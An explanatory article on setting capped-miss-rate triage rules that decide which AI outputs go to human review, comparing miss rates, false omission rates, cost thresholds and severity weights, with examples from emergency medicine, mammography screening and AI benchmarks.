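# Triage rules with a capped miss rate for sending AI outputs to human review

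## How outputs are sorted for human review

Triage sorts an AI system's outputs into those that people check before anyone relies on them and those that go out unchecked. Organisations do this because AI systems now produce more than people can read. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts with assistants that write answers about documents and tables faster than people can check them. Any answer below the reviewers' cut-off reaches its user as the model wrote it. The same problem arises with code changes, database records and the actions of software agents.

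A triage rule sorts outputs into two tiers. Outputs in the review tier are sent to people, and outputs in the low-risk tier go through unchecked. A flawed output is one that a careful reviewer with full information would have stopped or corrected. Almost any rule that does not send every output to review will let some flawed outputs into the low-risk tier. A capped triage rule limits in advance the share of flawed outputs that may end up there.

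### An example with 10,000 answers

Suppose a company's AI assistant drafts 10,000 answers to customers in a week, and 200 of them contain a serious error. The company's triage rule releases 6,000 answers without review and sends the other 4,000 to staff. Ten of the 6,000 are flawed. Each answer is either flawed or sound, and staff either review it or do not, which gives four groups:

| | Low-risk tier (no review) | Review tier | Total |
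|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Sound | 5,990 | 3,810 | 9,800 |
| Total | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

The misses are the ten flawed answers that nobody reviewed. The miss rate is their share of all flawed answers, 10 out of 200, or 5%. Dividing the ten misses by the 6,000 released answers gives about 0.17%, which is a different measure. A cap is the highest miss rate the company will accept. This rule meets a cap of 5% but not a cap of 1%, which would allow only two misses. The review load is the share of all answers that people review, here 40%.

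The 190 flawed answers in the review tier reach a reviewer who may stop them, but the miss rate does not measure whether the reviewer does. Staff must also read the 3,810 sound answers in that tier, about twenty for each flawed one. The company uses triage to avoid reviewing the 5,990 sound answers in the other tier. A random selection of 4,000 answers would include about 80 of the 200 flawed ones, so a rule that finds 190 must be using real information about where the errors are.

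### One score and one threshold

That information is usually a score that rises with the suspected chance of a flaw. The score can come from a checklist that people wrote or from a trained model, such as a language model acting as judge. The rule sends an output to review if its score is at or above a threshold, and otherwise puts it in the low-risk tier.

Say the company's scores run from 0 to 100 and its threshold is 30. Two other thresholds would have sorted the same 10,000 answers like this:

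| Threshold | Answers without review | Misses | Miss rate | Review load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8,000 | 30 | 15% | 20% |
| 30 | 6,000 | 10 | 5% | 40% |
| 15 | 3,500 | 2 | 1% | 65% |

Lowering the threshold from 30 to 15 cuts the misses from ten to two but adds 2,500 reviews, because answers scoring between 15 and 30 join those already in the review tier. As long as the scores stay the same, lowering the threshold can never shrink the review tier or increase the misses. The added reviews also find fewer flawed answers as the threshold falls. The 2,000 answers scoring 50 and up include 170 flawed ones, or about one in twelve. The next 2,000 include twenty, and the 2,500 after that include eight, fewer than one in three hundred.

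The company can meet the same cap with fewer reviews only if it has a better score, one that puts more of the flawed answers near the top of the range. Otherwise it faces the tradeoff that *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes for a system that scores code changes by risk, where a stricter threshold lowers the risk but leaves less to automate.

With real confidence scores, the review burden can rise steeply and in jumps as the target rises. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of AI agents for business use, compared how much human review several systems needed at three successively higher targets. With Anthropic's Opus 5, the share of cases needing review rose from 0.8% to 22.4% to 37.9%. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, every case needed review at the upper two targets. Where a system's confidence took only a few distinct values, the review burden stayed flat from one target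 to the next and then jumped. This happens because a threshold cannot divide a group of outputs that all have the same score, so the whole group either goes out or goes to staff.

### Release, review or block

Many systems add a second, higher threshold, above which the system blocks an output without asking anyone. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, write down the general form for any yes-or-no decision. Let *p* be the estimated probability that an output is flawed, *τ*ₗ the lower threshold and *τ*ᵤ the upper one. The rule is then:

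- release if *p* < *τ*ₗ
- review if *τ*ₗ ≤ *p* < *τ*ᵤ
- block if *p* ≥ *τ*ᵤ

If the probabilities are accurate, the expected number of misses is the sum of *p* over all outputs below the lower threshold, and the expected number of sound outputs wrongly blocked is the sum of 1 − *p* over all outputs at or above the upper threshold. Each threshold therefore controls one kind of mistake, and a cap on misses constrains only the lower one. Muric and Minton make the optimistic assumption that the reviewer never errs, but each threshold would still control its own kind of mistake without it.

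In the running example, suppose 150 of the 4,000 answers in the review tier score above 90, and 90 of those 150 are flawed. If the company blocks all 150, the review load falls from 40% to 38.5% and the number of misses stays at ten. But 60 sound answers never reach a customer, and because no staff member sees them, the company doesn't learn that they were sound.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested both forms on 970 benchmark prompts, 720 labelled harmful and 250 benign. Unlike in the company's setting, requests were scored before a small language model answered them, and no human reviewed the answers. A decision model called Jev did both the scoring and the review. With a single threshold of 0.50, 17 harmful prompts were answered and 27 benign ones were not. The two-threshold version let prompts pass below 0.30, blocked them at 0.90 or above,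 and had Jev check the answers to those in between. It left 10 benign prompts unanswered but let 40 harmful ones through. Jev checked 79 answers, about 8% of the prompts.

According to their breakdown of outcomes, only 11 of the 40 had scored below 0.30 and skipped the second check. The other 29 went through it, and Jev released them because the small model's answer scored as harmless. At most 11 of the misses are therefore due to the triage rule, and the rest are due to the reviewer. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari retuned both versions to turn away the same number of benign prompts, the version with the second threshold still did modestly better, but not consistently on prompts they had set aside for testing. Two thresholds are therefore useful mostly because they spare people from reading outputs that are almost certainly bad.

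### Capping misses, fixing the load, minimising cost

The company still has to choose a threshold. It could cap its miss rate by setting the highest threshold that lets no more than 5% of flawed answers go out unreviewed, and accept the resulting review load. Its staff can read 4,000 answers a week, so it could instead send them the 4,000 with the highest scores. Or it could estimate the cost of each review and each miss and choose the threshold with the lowest total cost.

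On the numbers above, all three approaches can give a threshold of 30, but they behave differently when conditions change. Suppose the volume doubles to 20,000 answers, 400 of them flawed, and the score works as well as before. With the miss rate capped, the threshold stays at 30 and the company has to find people for 8,000 reviews. If the company instead keeps to 4,000 reviews, the threshold rises to 50 and 60 flawed answers reach customers, a miss rate of 15%.

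A fixed review load can also make a low miss rate impossible. Park and colleagues built a test of 720 answers, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. Even a perfect ranking would catch only 144 of the 360 wrong answers, leaving 60% unreviewed. Their risk score left 60.5%, and random selection left 80%. They also tested a queue that weighed risk together with the severity of an error and how readily the available evidence would correct it. This queue left about the same share unreviewed (60.0%), but it contained about 102 wrong answers that the evidence could repair, against 43 in the risk-only queue. The benchmark itself defines which answers are repairable, and no human reviewers were involved, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, a miss rate counts all flawed outputs equally, regardless of their severity or whether a reviewer could have fixed them.

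The cost rule can take such differences into account if someone supplies the prices. Suppose one miss costs the company as much as 200 reviews. Reviewing an answer is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a flaw is above 1 in 200, assuming the reviewer catches it. Answers that score between 30 and 50 are flawed about once in 100, so they go to staff. Those between 15 and 30 are flawed about once in 300, so they go out unreviewed, and the threshold is 30. If a miss costs as much as 1,000 reviews, the threshold drops to 15. Setting the prices is difficult, particularly when the two costs come in different units, as Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) point out in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. Few hospitals would want to say how many minutes of a pharmacist's time equal one wrong dose. Even with prices, a cost rule sets no upper limit on misses, so if reviewing becomes expensive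 enough, the cheapest policy is to let more errors through.

Franc and colleagues proved that minimising cost, limiting error among accepted cases and guaranteeing a minimum share of accepted cases all lead to the same form of rule, with only the threshold changing. The rule accepts a case when its risk is below the threshold, hands it over when the risk is above, and if necessary decides at random when the two are equal. Their limit applies to errors among accepted cases rather than to the miss rate, but the same reasoning applies, since for any given number of reviews, sending the riskiest outputs leaves the fewest flawed ones unreviewed.

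The same system can still look very different under the two limits. *DelistBench* (2026), a test of AI models that fill in databases of corporate events, aimed for at most 5% error among the records that a risk model accepted automatically. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, the risk model accepted 72.7% of the records, and 3.7% of those were wrong. Most of that success came from easy negatives. The risk models accepted only 2.1% to 18.9% of the positive records, depending on the AI model, and 44.4% to 70.6% of those were wrong.

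### Where the idea comes from

The reject option, which lets a machine decline to decide a doubtful case, comes from character recognition. In the 1950s C. K. Chow, of the Burroughs Corporation, worked on machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques. His 1957 paper, which Agrawala reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), let the machine reject ambiguous characters and proposed two ways to judge its performance. One weighs the consequences of errors against those of rejections, since reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine. The other minimises errors at a given rejection rate. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out the best rejection rule and the general relation between errors and rejections. As Hellman and Raviv state the rule in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*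 (1970), the machine rejects a case when the probability of the most likely reading is below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is relative to a rejection. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that this gives the two-threshold rule when there are two classes. If a rejection is a fifth as bad as an error, the machine decides when the probability of one class is above 0.8 or below 0.2 and rejects in between. Chow also found that the slope of the curve of errors against rejections equals the rejection threshold. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that rejections are therefore most effective at first and become less so as errors become rarer. The company's last 2,500 reviews, which produced eight catches, show the same pattern. In a later system for reading handwriting at NIST, the US standards institute, rejected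 characters went to a human transcriber. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes handing uncertain predictions to a human expert as a main use of the method.

Emergency medicine approached the problem by looking for patients who could safely go home. *A study to derive a clinical decision rule for triage* (Hess, Wells and colleagues, 2008) reports that chest pain is the second most common complaint in North American emergency departments, and cites US data in which doctors misdiagnosed 2.1% of heart attacks. Guidelines at the time did not identify which patients hospitals could discharge without further testing, so many low-risk patients went to observation units. Hess's group used data on 2,718 patients at three sites to build the North American Chest Pain Rule, which classifies a patient as low-risk only if five warning signs are all absent.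 *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk* reports that none of the 497 low-risk patients had a major cardiac event within 30 days, although the confidence interval still allowed a miss rate of up to 2.8%. *A comparative analysis of risk stratification tools for emergency department patients* describes a later comparison in which the rule again had no misses but classified only 4.4% of patients as fit for early discharge. The HEART score, another checklist, classified 20% as fit and missed about 1% of the patients with acute heart disease. In triage terms, the North American rule had a review load of more than 95%.

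## What counts as a miss

The HEART score's 1% miss rate is the share of patients with acute heart disease whom the score missed. Other researchers divide the misses by the number of patients a rule clears, which makes the same result look much safer. *YEARS clinical decision rule for diagnosing pulmonary embolism* covers 748 primary-care patients with a suspected clot in the lung. A short checklist and a blood test cleared 603 of them, and three of those had a clot diagnosed within three months. The study reports this as a failure rate of 0.50%. But only 41 of the 748 had a clot, so the rule missed 7.3% of the clots.

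### Three ways to count

Write *M* for the number of misses, *F* for all flawed outputs, *L* for the outputs in the low-risk tier and *N* for all outputs. Then:

- miss rate = *M* / *F*
- false omission rate = *M* / *L*
- misses per 10,000 outputs = 10,000 × *M* / *N*

In the running example these come to 5%, about 0.17% and 10. Medical papers usually give the complements of the two rates, so a miss rate of 5% appears as a sensitivity of 95%, and a false omission rate of 0.17% appears as a negative predictive value of 99.83%.

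One formula connects the two rates:

false omission rate = miss rate × base rate ÷ share of outputs released

For the company this is 5% × 2% ÷ 60%, which again gives 0.17%. Because the base rate is only 2%, the false omission rate is low even for a bad rule. If the company had picked its 6,000 unreviewed answers at random, its miss rate would be 60%, but its false omission rate would be only 2%.

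If the company reviews every output, its miss rate is zero. The false omission rate is then undefined, because its formula divides by the number of unreviewed outputs, which is zero. *The Dutch Draw* (2022), a paper on baselines for yes-or-no predictions, excludes that case.

### When a cap on the false omission rate is empty

A company that releases every answer without review has a miss rate of 100%, but its false omission rate equals the base rate. If 200 of 10,000 answers are flawed, any cap of 2% or more on the false omission rate would allow the company to stop reviewing altogether.

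Screening for breast cancer has an even lower base rate. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, analysed 114,229 mammograms, of which 864, or 0.76%, came from patients with breast cancer confirmed within 12 months. A hospital could meet a 1% cap on the false omission rate with no radiologist reading any of the exams, and it would miss all 864 cancers. A 0.5% cap would require some review, but on the study's figures the hospital could still leave 110,609 exams (97%) unread and miss 550 of the cancers.

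A nearly useless test can look good for the same reason. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* (Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues, 2019) discusses the O'Brien test, a physical exam for a type of shoulder injury. In pooled results, the test misses 34% of the injuries and is positive in 64% of people without one. Where 6% of patients have the injury, 94% of those who test negative are free of it, but a doctor who declared every patient uninjured without testing would also be right 94% of the time.

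Two studies of chest x-rays have almost the same false omission rate but very different miss rates. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of AI systems that pick out normal x-rays so that no radiologist has to read them. In an Indian study of about a million x-rays, the system passed 1,011 of 3,033 abnormal images as normal, a miss rate of one third. In a Russian study of 575,549 x-rays, the system passed 290 of about 260,000 abnormal images, a miss rate of about 0.1%. The false omission rate is about 0.1% in both studies because abnormal images were much rarer in the Indian one. The reviewers rebuilt both sets of counts from published accuracy figures, so the counts are approximate.

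### Gross, net and adjusted misses

Bernstein and colleagues wanted to know how many exams a hospital could leave unread, and with what consequences. They took mammograms from one site, dated 2006 to 2023, and scored each with Mirai, an open-source model that estimates the risk of breast cancer within a year. They then simulated a rule that leaves exams at or below a threshold score unread. Radiologists had read every exam, so the researchers could check what the radiologists had done with the ones the rule would have skipped.

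Misses can be counted in three ways. The gross count is every cancer among the exams that triage would leave unread. The net count leaves out the cancers that radiologists had also missed when they read those exams, since those patients would have been no better off without triage. The adjusted count also subtracts the extra cancers that radiologists might find among the exams they still read. Dividing each count by the number of unread exams gives a false omission rate.

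| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Exams left unread | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Gross misses | 49 | 223 |
| Net misses | 30 | 141 |
| Adjusted misses, assuming 30% | 0 | 121 |
| Gross false omission rate | 0.12% | 0.26% |
| Net false omission rate | 0.07% | 0.17% |
| Adjusted false omission rate | 0.00% | 0.14% |
| Gross miss rate (of 864 cancers) | 5.7% | 25.8% |

The threshold of 0.20 comes from Youden's J, a standard formula that picks the point with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. The paper calls this threshold mathematically optimal, but the formula gives one percentage point of cancers the same weight as one percentage point of healthy exams. These data have about 131 healthy exams for every cancer, so the formula treats one missed cancer as no worse than 131 extra readings, a trade-off few patients would accept. The rule would also have spared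 5,803 women without cancer a recall for further tests, a benefit that none of the three counts includes.

Bernstein and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.05 because it adds no missed cancers overall, but this assumes that radiologists would catch some of the cancers they had missed before. Radiologists had missed 148 of the 864 cancers, and 129 of those were in exams they would still read at this threshold. The researchers suppose that radiologists would now catch 30% of the 129, or about 39, which would more than offset the 30 net misses. They have reasons to expect some gain, since radiologists would read fewer exams, a larger share of those exams would show cancer, and the radiologists would know that the AI had kept them for review. But they state that the true share is unknown and that 30% is "for illustrative purposes only".

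The result is sensitive to that number, and the 30 net misses disappear only if the gain is at least 23%. With a 10% gain, about 17 additional women would have a missed cancer. At the threshold of 0.20, no gain would be large enough, because the radiologists had missed only 66 cancers among the exams they would still read, and finding all of them would leave 75 additional misses. To measure the gain instead of assuming it, the researchers propose having radiologists read the same images with and without triage. Their data also come from one site, have no breakdown by age or breast density, and leave out cancers that appeared after 12 months.

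The net count is the right one for deciding whether triage makes patients worse off than they are now, but it takes present practice as the standard. At 0.20 it leaves out 82 cancers because radiologists had also missed them, although a better reader might have seen some of them. It also requires a human decision on every output in the low-risk tier. A hospital has these decisions in its archive, but a company usually doesn't have them for its AI's answers. The gross count fits the definition of a flawed output better because it doesn't depend on what the present reviewers would have caught.

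### Which rate for which purpose

Baeyens and colleagues argue that clinicians should avoid sensitivity, and with it the miss rate, because both are calculated among people already known to be ill, while a patient with a negative result wants to know the chance of being ill. Similarly, a customer who receives an unreviewed answer wants to know the chance that it is wrong, which is the false omission rate. To estimate this rate, the company needs to check a sample from only the low-risk tier.

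Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, tested a rule that silences alarms for a dangerous heart rhythm in intensive care, where most such alarms are false. They capped the false omission rate, the share of silenced alarms that were genuine, which they think is the rate a clinician would ask about. With a 5% cap, the rule silenced 105 of 4,323 genuine alarms (2.4%). With a 10% cap, it silenced 690 (16%). Part of the gap between these results arose because no threshold met the 5% cap in four of the 15 test runs, so the rule silenced nothing in those runs. Still, few readers would guess from a 10% cap that the rule would silence a sixth of the genuine alarms.

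The disagreement arises because a clinician with one patient and one test result needs the false omission rate, while a clinician responsible for every patient on the ward needs the miss rate. Setting a cap on a triage rule is like the second clinician's decision, so the miss rate suits it better. A company also can't improve its miss rate by adding easy material to the low-risk tier. If it added 4,000 automatic order confirmations, all correct, its false omission rate would fall from 0.17% to 0.10%, but the same ten bad answers would go out. The false omission rate also depends on the base rate, so a figure from one setting may not hold in another.

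For this reason, researchers can measure a miss rate on a test set with a far higher share of flawed cases than occurs in practice. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* used 2,652 exams, of which 653 showed cancer. It found that an AI score could cut the reading workload by 47% while excluding 7% of true-positive exams, or by 17% while excluding 1%. A false omission rate from that test set would be of little use to a clinic where fewer than one exam in a hundred shows cancer.

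To measure the miss rate, the company has to find flawed answers in both tiers, and when flaws are rare there are few to count. In the lung-clot study, one more missed clot would have raised the miss rate from 7.3% to 9.8%. Capping the miss rate also doesn't cap the number of flawed answers that reach customers. If half of the 10,000 answers were flawed, 250 flawed answers would still reach customers at a 5% miss rate.

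Misses per 10,000 outputs measure that damage directly, so they suit a budget for complaints or compensation. They are a poor way to cap a triage rule, because a rule can meet the cap while finding few of the flaws. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) show this in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* for a similar cap, which limits errors of all kinds as a share of all patients. They tested a model that predicts death within two years on 123 people with lung cancer, 28 of whom died in that time. The error rate was 9%, within the 10% target, but the rule cleared 39% of the patients who died, and 14.8% of those it cleared died. These figures are averages over 200 random splits of a small group.

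Capping misses at 10% of all cases would allow an even larger share of events to be missed. If 22.8% of cases are events, up to 10/22.8 of them, or about 44%, can be misses. For the company, a limit of 100 misses per 10,000 answers would allow it to miss half of its 200 flawed answers.

### Trivial slips and disasters

All three rates count a misspelt name and a wrong drug dose as one miss each. *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024) tested how much this matters on x-rays from 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals, 1,231 of which had abnormal findings. The researchers set the AI's threshold so that it missed exactly as many abnormal x-rays as the hospitals' own radiology reports had, 158 each, a miss rate of 12.8%. A radiologist who didn't know which reader had made each mistake then graded them by severity:

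| Severity of miss | AI | Radiology reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |

A critical miss was one where the grader would have called the referring doctor at once, checked the patient's file or asked for follow-up imaging. An insignificant miss needed no action. At the same overall miss rate, the AI made nearly twice as many critical misses as the reports. It had to lower its overall miss rate to 4.6% to make no more critical misses than they did. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), lead author Louis Lind Plesner suggests that radiologists consider the patient's situation when reading an image and the AI does not.

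An organisation can count only serious errors as flaws. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) scored AI translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, by their risk of error. Reviewing the riskiest 20% would catch an estimated 40.0% of major errors and 30.5% of all errors. The rule's miss rate is therefore 60% if only major errors count and 69.5% if all errors count. A panel of language models, not human translators, decided which errors were major.

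Another solution is to weight each error by its severity. The weighted miss rate is the total weight of the missed errors divided by the total weight of all errors. Suppose 20 of the company's 200 flawed answers are dangerous and have a weight of 10 each, and the other 180 are slips with a weight of 1 each, for a total weight of 380. The plain miss rate for ten misses is 5%, whichever answers are missed. The weighted miss rate is 10/380, or 2.6%, if all ten are slips, and 100/380, or 26%, if all ten are dangerous.

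Weighting errors by severity can change which system looks best. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), a test of AI voice agents, gives errors that threaten life a weight of 10, financial loss or fraud 5, failures of duty to vulnerable customers 4, privacy breaches 2 and poor service 1. Its ranking of 32 systems by weighted risk agreed only moderately with their ranking by accuracy (rank correlation 0.48, where 1 means the same order). The test measured wrong decisions on calls, not triage, but under a weighted cap on misses, the weights could likewise change which triage rule looks best.

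Someone has to make up the weights. On that scale two frauds are exactly as bad as one threat to life, and no measurement supports this. A weighted cap also lets an organisation offset a disaster by avoiding enough slips. *CHOIR* (2026), a study of injury severity in road crashes, adapts a theorem that caps the total weight of omissions, averaged over all cases, at β × κ, where κ is the largest weight and β is a limit that the user sets. With a largest weight of 10 and β at 0.001, the cap allows a total weight of 100 per 10,000 cases, which could be 100 slips of weight 1 or ten disasters of weight 10.

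A separate cap for dangerous errors prevents this exchange. If the company also allowed at most 5% of its 20 dangerous answers to go out unreviewed, it could miss only one. The separate cap is easier to defend when people can agree on which errors are dangerous but not on how many slips a dangerous error is worth.

### A cap that holds only on average

A low overall miss rate can also hide a much higher rate in one group of cases. Suppose 20 of the company's 200 flawed answers went to customers writing in Spanish, and the rule missed eight of those 20 and two of the other 180. The miss rate is 40% for Spanish and 1.1% for everyone else, but 5% overall. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the worst case, in which a method stays within the cap for the majority, breaks it entirely for a minority, and has no way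 to detect the problem.

This happened in the intensive care study. About 6% of the alarms came without a usable pulse signal. Under the 5% cap, 16 of the 213 silenced alarms in this group were genuine (7.5%), compared with 180 of 6,133 (2.9%) where all the signals were present. The researchers repeated the test with three random starting points, so the counts include the same alarms several times, but the group did worse every time. Syed and Yasaei add that this doesn't mean a genuine alarm in the group was more likely to be silenced, because the figures are false omission rates. A finding of unequal treatment can therefore also depend on which rate is used.

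Separate caps for each group fix the problem but flag more of the output. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) studies models that outline lesions on skin and breast images, paired with a second model that warns where the outline may be wrong. With a single cap on the share of wrong pixels without a warning, the method met its target overall but missed about a third of the errors far from the outline. Separate caps for the area near the outline and the rest of the image brought both close to the target. The warnings then covered 1.6 and 4.9 percentage points more of the image on average for the two image types, and much more on the hardest images. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) found the same pattern when a model labelled exam questions. The error rate stayed under the limit overall but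 exceeded it on machine learning questions, and separate limits brought all three subjects within the limit.

Group caps are difficult because each group needs enough flawed cases to set a threshold. Syed and Yasaei judged their group without a pulse signal too small for that. They note that refusing to silence any alarm in the group would add few alarms, because it makes up so little of the total. The company could likewise send all Spanish answers to staff, if there are few enough of them.

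### When people disagree about the flaw

Each of these rates depends on who decides which outputs are flawed. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* used AI to compare 25,104 x-rays with the reports that radiologists had written on them. An outside radiologist reviewed the discrepancies and identified 47 clinically relevant findings that the reports had missed. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed only 35 of these, which lowers the number of misses by a quarter.

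Model judges can be stricter than people. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studied AI-written clinical notes, where the flaw is often something left out. A panel of models had rejected 40 suspected omissions as not worth counting, and a model auditor concluded that three of them were real. A clinician then read ten of the 40, including those three, abstained on two of the other seven, and found no real omission in the remaining eight. One clinician reading ten cases can't settle the question, but the result is a reason not to treat a model's labels as a measured miss rate.

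How researchers look for flaws also affects how many they find. Geersing, Takada and colleagues (2022), in *Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings*, pooled 23 studies of rules for excluding lung clots. They suspect some newer rules appeared less safe than in their original trials because more of the cleared patients had scans, which can show small clots that may not matter. The original trials relied more on follow-up, where a harmless clot could go unnoticed.

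If a second reviewer decides that three of the company's ten misses were acceptable after all, the miss rate falls to 7/197, or 3.6%. If the first reviewer overlooked flaws in six of the 5,990 released answers marked as sound, the rate rises to 16/206, or 7.8%. Either correction changes the number of misses by more than the two that a 1% cap allows.

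## How low the cap should be

Whether the company should cap its miss rate at 1%, 5% or 15% depends on what a review costs and what it prevents.

### The risk at which a review pays for itself

A review costs the same whether or not the output is flawed. Call this cost *c*. If the output is flawed and the reviewer stops it, the company avoids a loss *L*. When the chance of a flaw is *p*, the expected gain from a review is *p* × *L* − *c*, which is zero at the break-even risk:

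*p* = *c* / *L*

Suppose a review costs $2 of staff time and a serious error costs $400 in refunds and lost customers. The break-even risk is 2/400, or 0.5%. The $2 review saves $4 on average if the answer has a 1% chance of a serious error, but only $1.20 if the chance is 0.3%.

This assumes a perfect reviewer. Let *r* be the reviewer catch rate, *f* the share of sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly stops, and *S* the cost of each such mistake. The expected gain is then *p* × *r* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *S* − *c*, and the break-even risk becomes:

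*p* = (*c* + *f* × *S*) / (*r* × *L* + *f* × *S*)

If staff catch 80% of flawed answers and wrongly stop 2% of sound ones at a cost of $20 each, the break-even risk rises from 0.5% to 0.75%. If they catch only half of flawed answers, it rises to 1.2%, and answers scoring between 30 and 50, about 1 in 100 of which are flawed, would no longer be worth reading.

The break-even risk applies to the least risky output that still gets a review, while a cap applies to all flawed outputs together. With a threshold of 30, the company stops reviewing where the risk falls from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 300. The average risk among released answers is 1 in 600, and the miss rate is 5%. The same figures can be used in reverse, to work out what price a cap puts on a miss. Assuming a perfect reviewer again:

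| Miss rate | Threshold | Cost of a miss at which this threshold is cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 50 | 12 to 100 reviews ($24 to $200) |
| 5% | 30 | 100 to 310 reviews ($200 to $620) |
| 1% | 15 | 310 to 1,750 reviews ($620 to $3,500) |

A company that caps its miss rate at 1% is therefore acting as if a bad answer cost it at least $620.

### The 2% threshold for chest pain

Doctors make the same calculation when they decide whether to order a test. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived a "testing threshold", the probability of disease below which a doctor should neither test nor treat. They also derived a higher threshold above which the doctor should treat without testing, much as some systems block the worst outputs without human review. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, write the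 testing threshold in the same form as the formula above, with the cost and harm of the test in place of *c*, the benefit of treating an ill patient in place of *L*, and the harm of treating a healthy one in place of *S*. They trace the calculation to Peirce, who used it in 1884 to work out the profit from predicting tornadoes.

Kline, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching*, applied the method to acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks, and calculated a threshold of 2.0%. Testing people at lower risk has drawbacks. By their account, 25% to 30% of low-risk patients given the full work-up get a false positive or unclear result, which usually leads to a hospital admission.

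They then estimated the risk of 7,059 new patients by looking up earlier patients with the same eight characteristics, such as age group, sex and sweating. Of the 1,670 patients whose estimated risk was below 2.0%, 28 (1.7%) had the syndrome within 30 days. Those 28 were 4.7% of all patients who had it, so a 2% limit on individual risk led to a miss rate of nearly 5%. Many of the 1,670 had estimates of 1% or 0%, so the estimates were probably somewhat too low. Kline and Johnson worked part-time for the company that sells the matching software, which clears more patients when the threshold is higher.

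### What doctors say they accept

Papers on chest pain give the acceptable miss rate as either 1% or 2%. The 1% comes from a survey of emergency physicians by Than, Herbert and colleagues (2013), *What is an acceptable risk of major adverse cardiac event*. The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) reports that 82% of the 1,029 respondents would accept a risk of at most 1% that a discharged patient has a major cardiac event within 30 days. Kline's group calculated the 2% threshold. *An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm* cites the survey for "less than 1%" and Kline for 2%. ACEP's 2018 policy combined the two numbers into an acceptable range of 1% to 2%, with which it said "the majority of patients and providers would agree".

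A survey from the same year suggests otherwise. Weinstock, Pallaci and colleagues (2021), in *Most Clinicians Are Still Not Comfortable Sending Chest Pain Patients Home*, put the final question of Than's survey to people at an emergency medicine conference in Las Vegas, before ACEP published its policy. The question concerned a fit person of about 50 to 60, and 509 clinicians answered:

| Highest acceptable risk of a missed event | Share of clinicians |
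|---|---|
| 0.01% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 33% |
| 0.25% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 13% |
| 1% | 23% |
| 2% | 6% |
| 4% | under 1% |

Only 29% chose 1% or 2%, and the median answer was 0.25%. Only about 6% would accept a 2% miss rate, the point at which, by Kline's calculation, further testing stops helping. Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues repeated the question at the 2021 conference, three years after ACEP's policy, and reported the results in *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event* (2022). Half of the 126 respondents still chose 0.1% or less. Both surveys relied on volunteers at a conference, and Samuels and colleagues note that the word "missed" may suggest poor practice and lawsuits.

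The question also leaves out the harm that admitting patients can cause. Weinstock and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 164 hospital patients suffers a preventable harm that contributes to their death. At that rate, admitting 1,000 people to catch a single event would contribute to about six deaths. People with low-risk chest pain are probably healthier than most inpatients, but the rate would have to be more than six times lower before admitting them saved lives on balance. A clinician whose limit is 0.1% when the calculated threshold is 2% gives a missed event twenty times as much weight, relative to the harm of testing, as the calculation does. Fear of being sued may explain part of the difference. Kline and colleagues think it is a main reason for testing low-risk patients, and Samuels and colleagues note that missed heart attacks are the leading cause of malpractice claims.

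Other surveys of emergency staff gave higher numbers. MDedge's *Discharge Error Rate for Chest Pain* reports that experienced emergency physicians at two Boston hospitals put the acceptable rate of wrong discharges between 1% and 5%, with a narrow majority at 1% to 2%. *Non-ED Providers Have Surprisingly Low Risk Tolerance* describes a survey in which emergency staff, asked about a family member arriving at the emergency department, would accept a 1% miss rate for nearly all of the dangerous conditions listed.

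Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues (2018), in *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, emailed 1,000 general practitioners in the Netherlands to ask how many missed cases and unnecessary referrals they would accept, and got 313 complete answers. For patients without typical symptoms, about 70% would accept missing between 0.1% and 1.0% of cases, and 75% would accept at most 50 unnecessary referrals for each real case. The researchers conclude that doctors relying on their own judgement cannot meet both limits. Keeping missed cases below 1% would mean referring almost everyone, while a maximum of 25 to 50 unnecessary referrals per real case would mean missing 1% to 5%.

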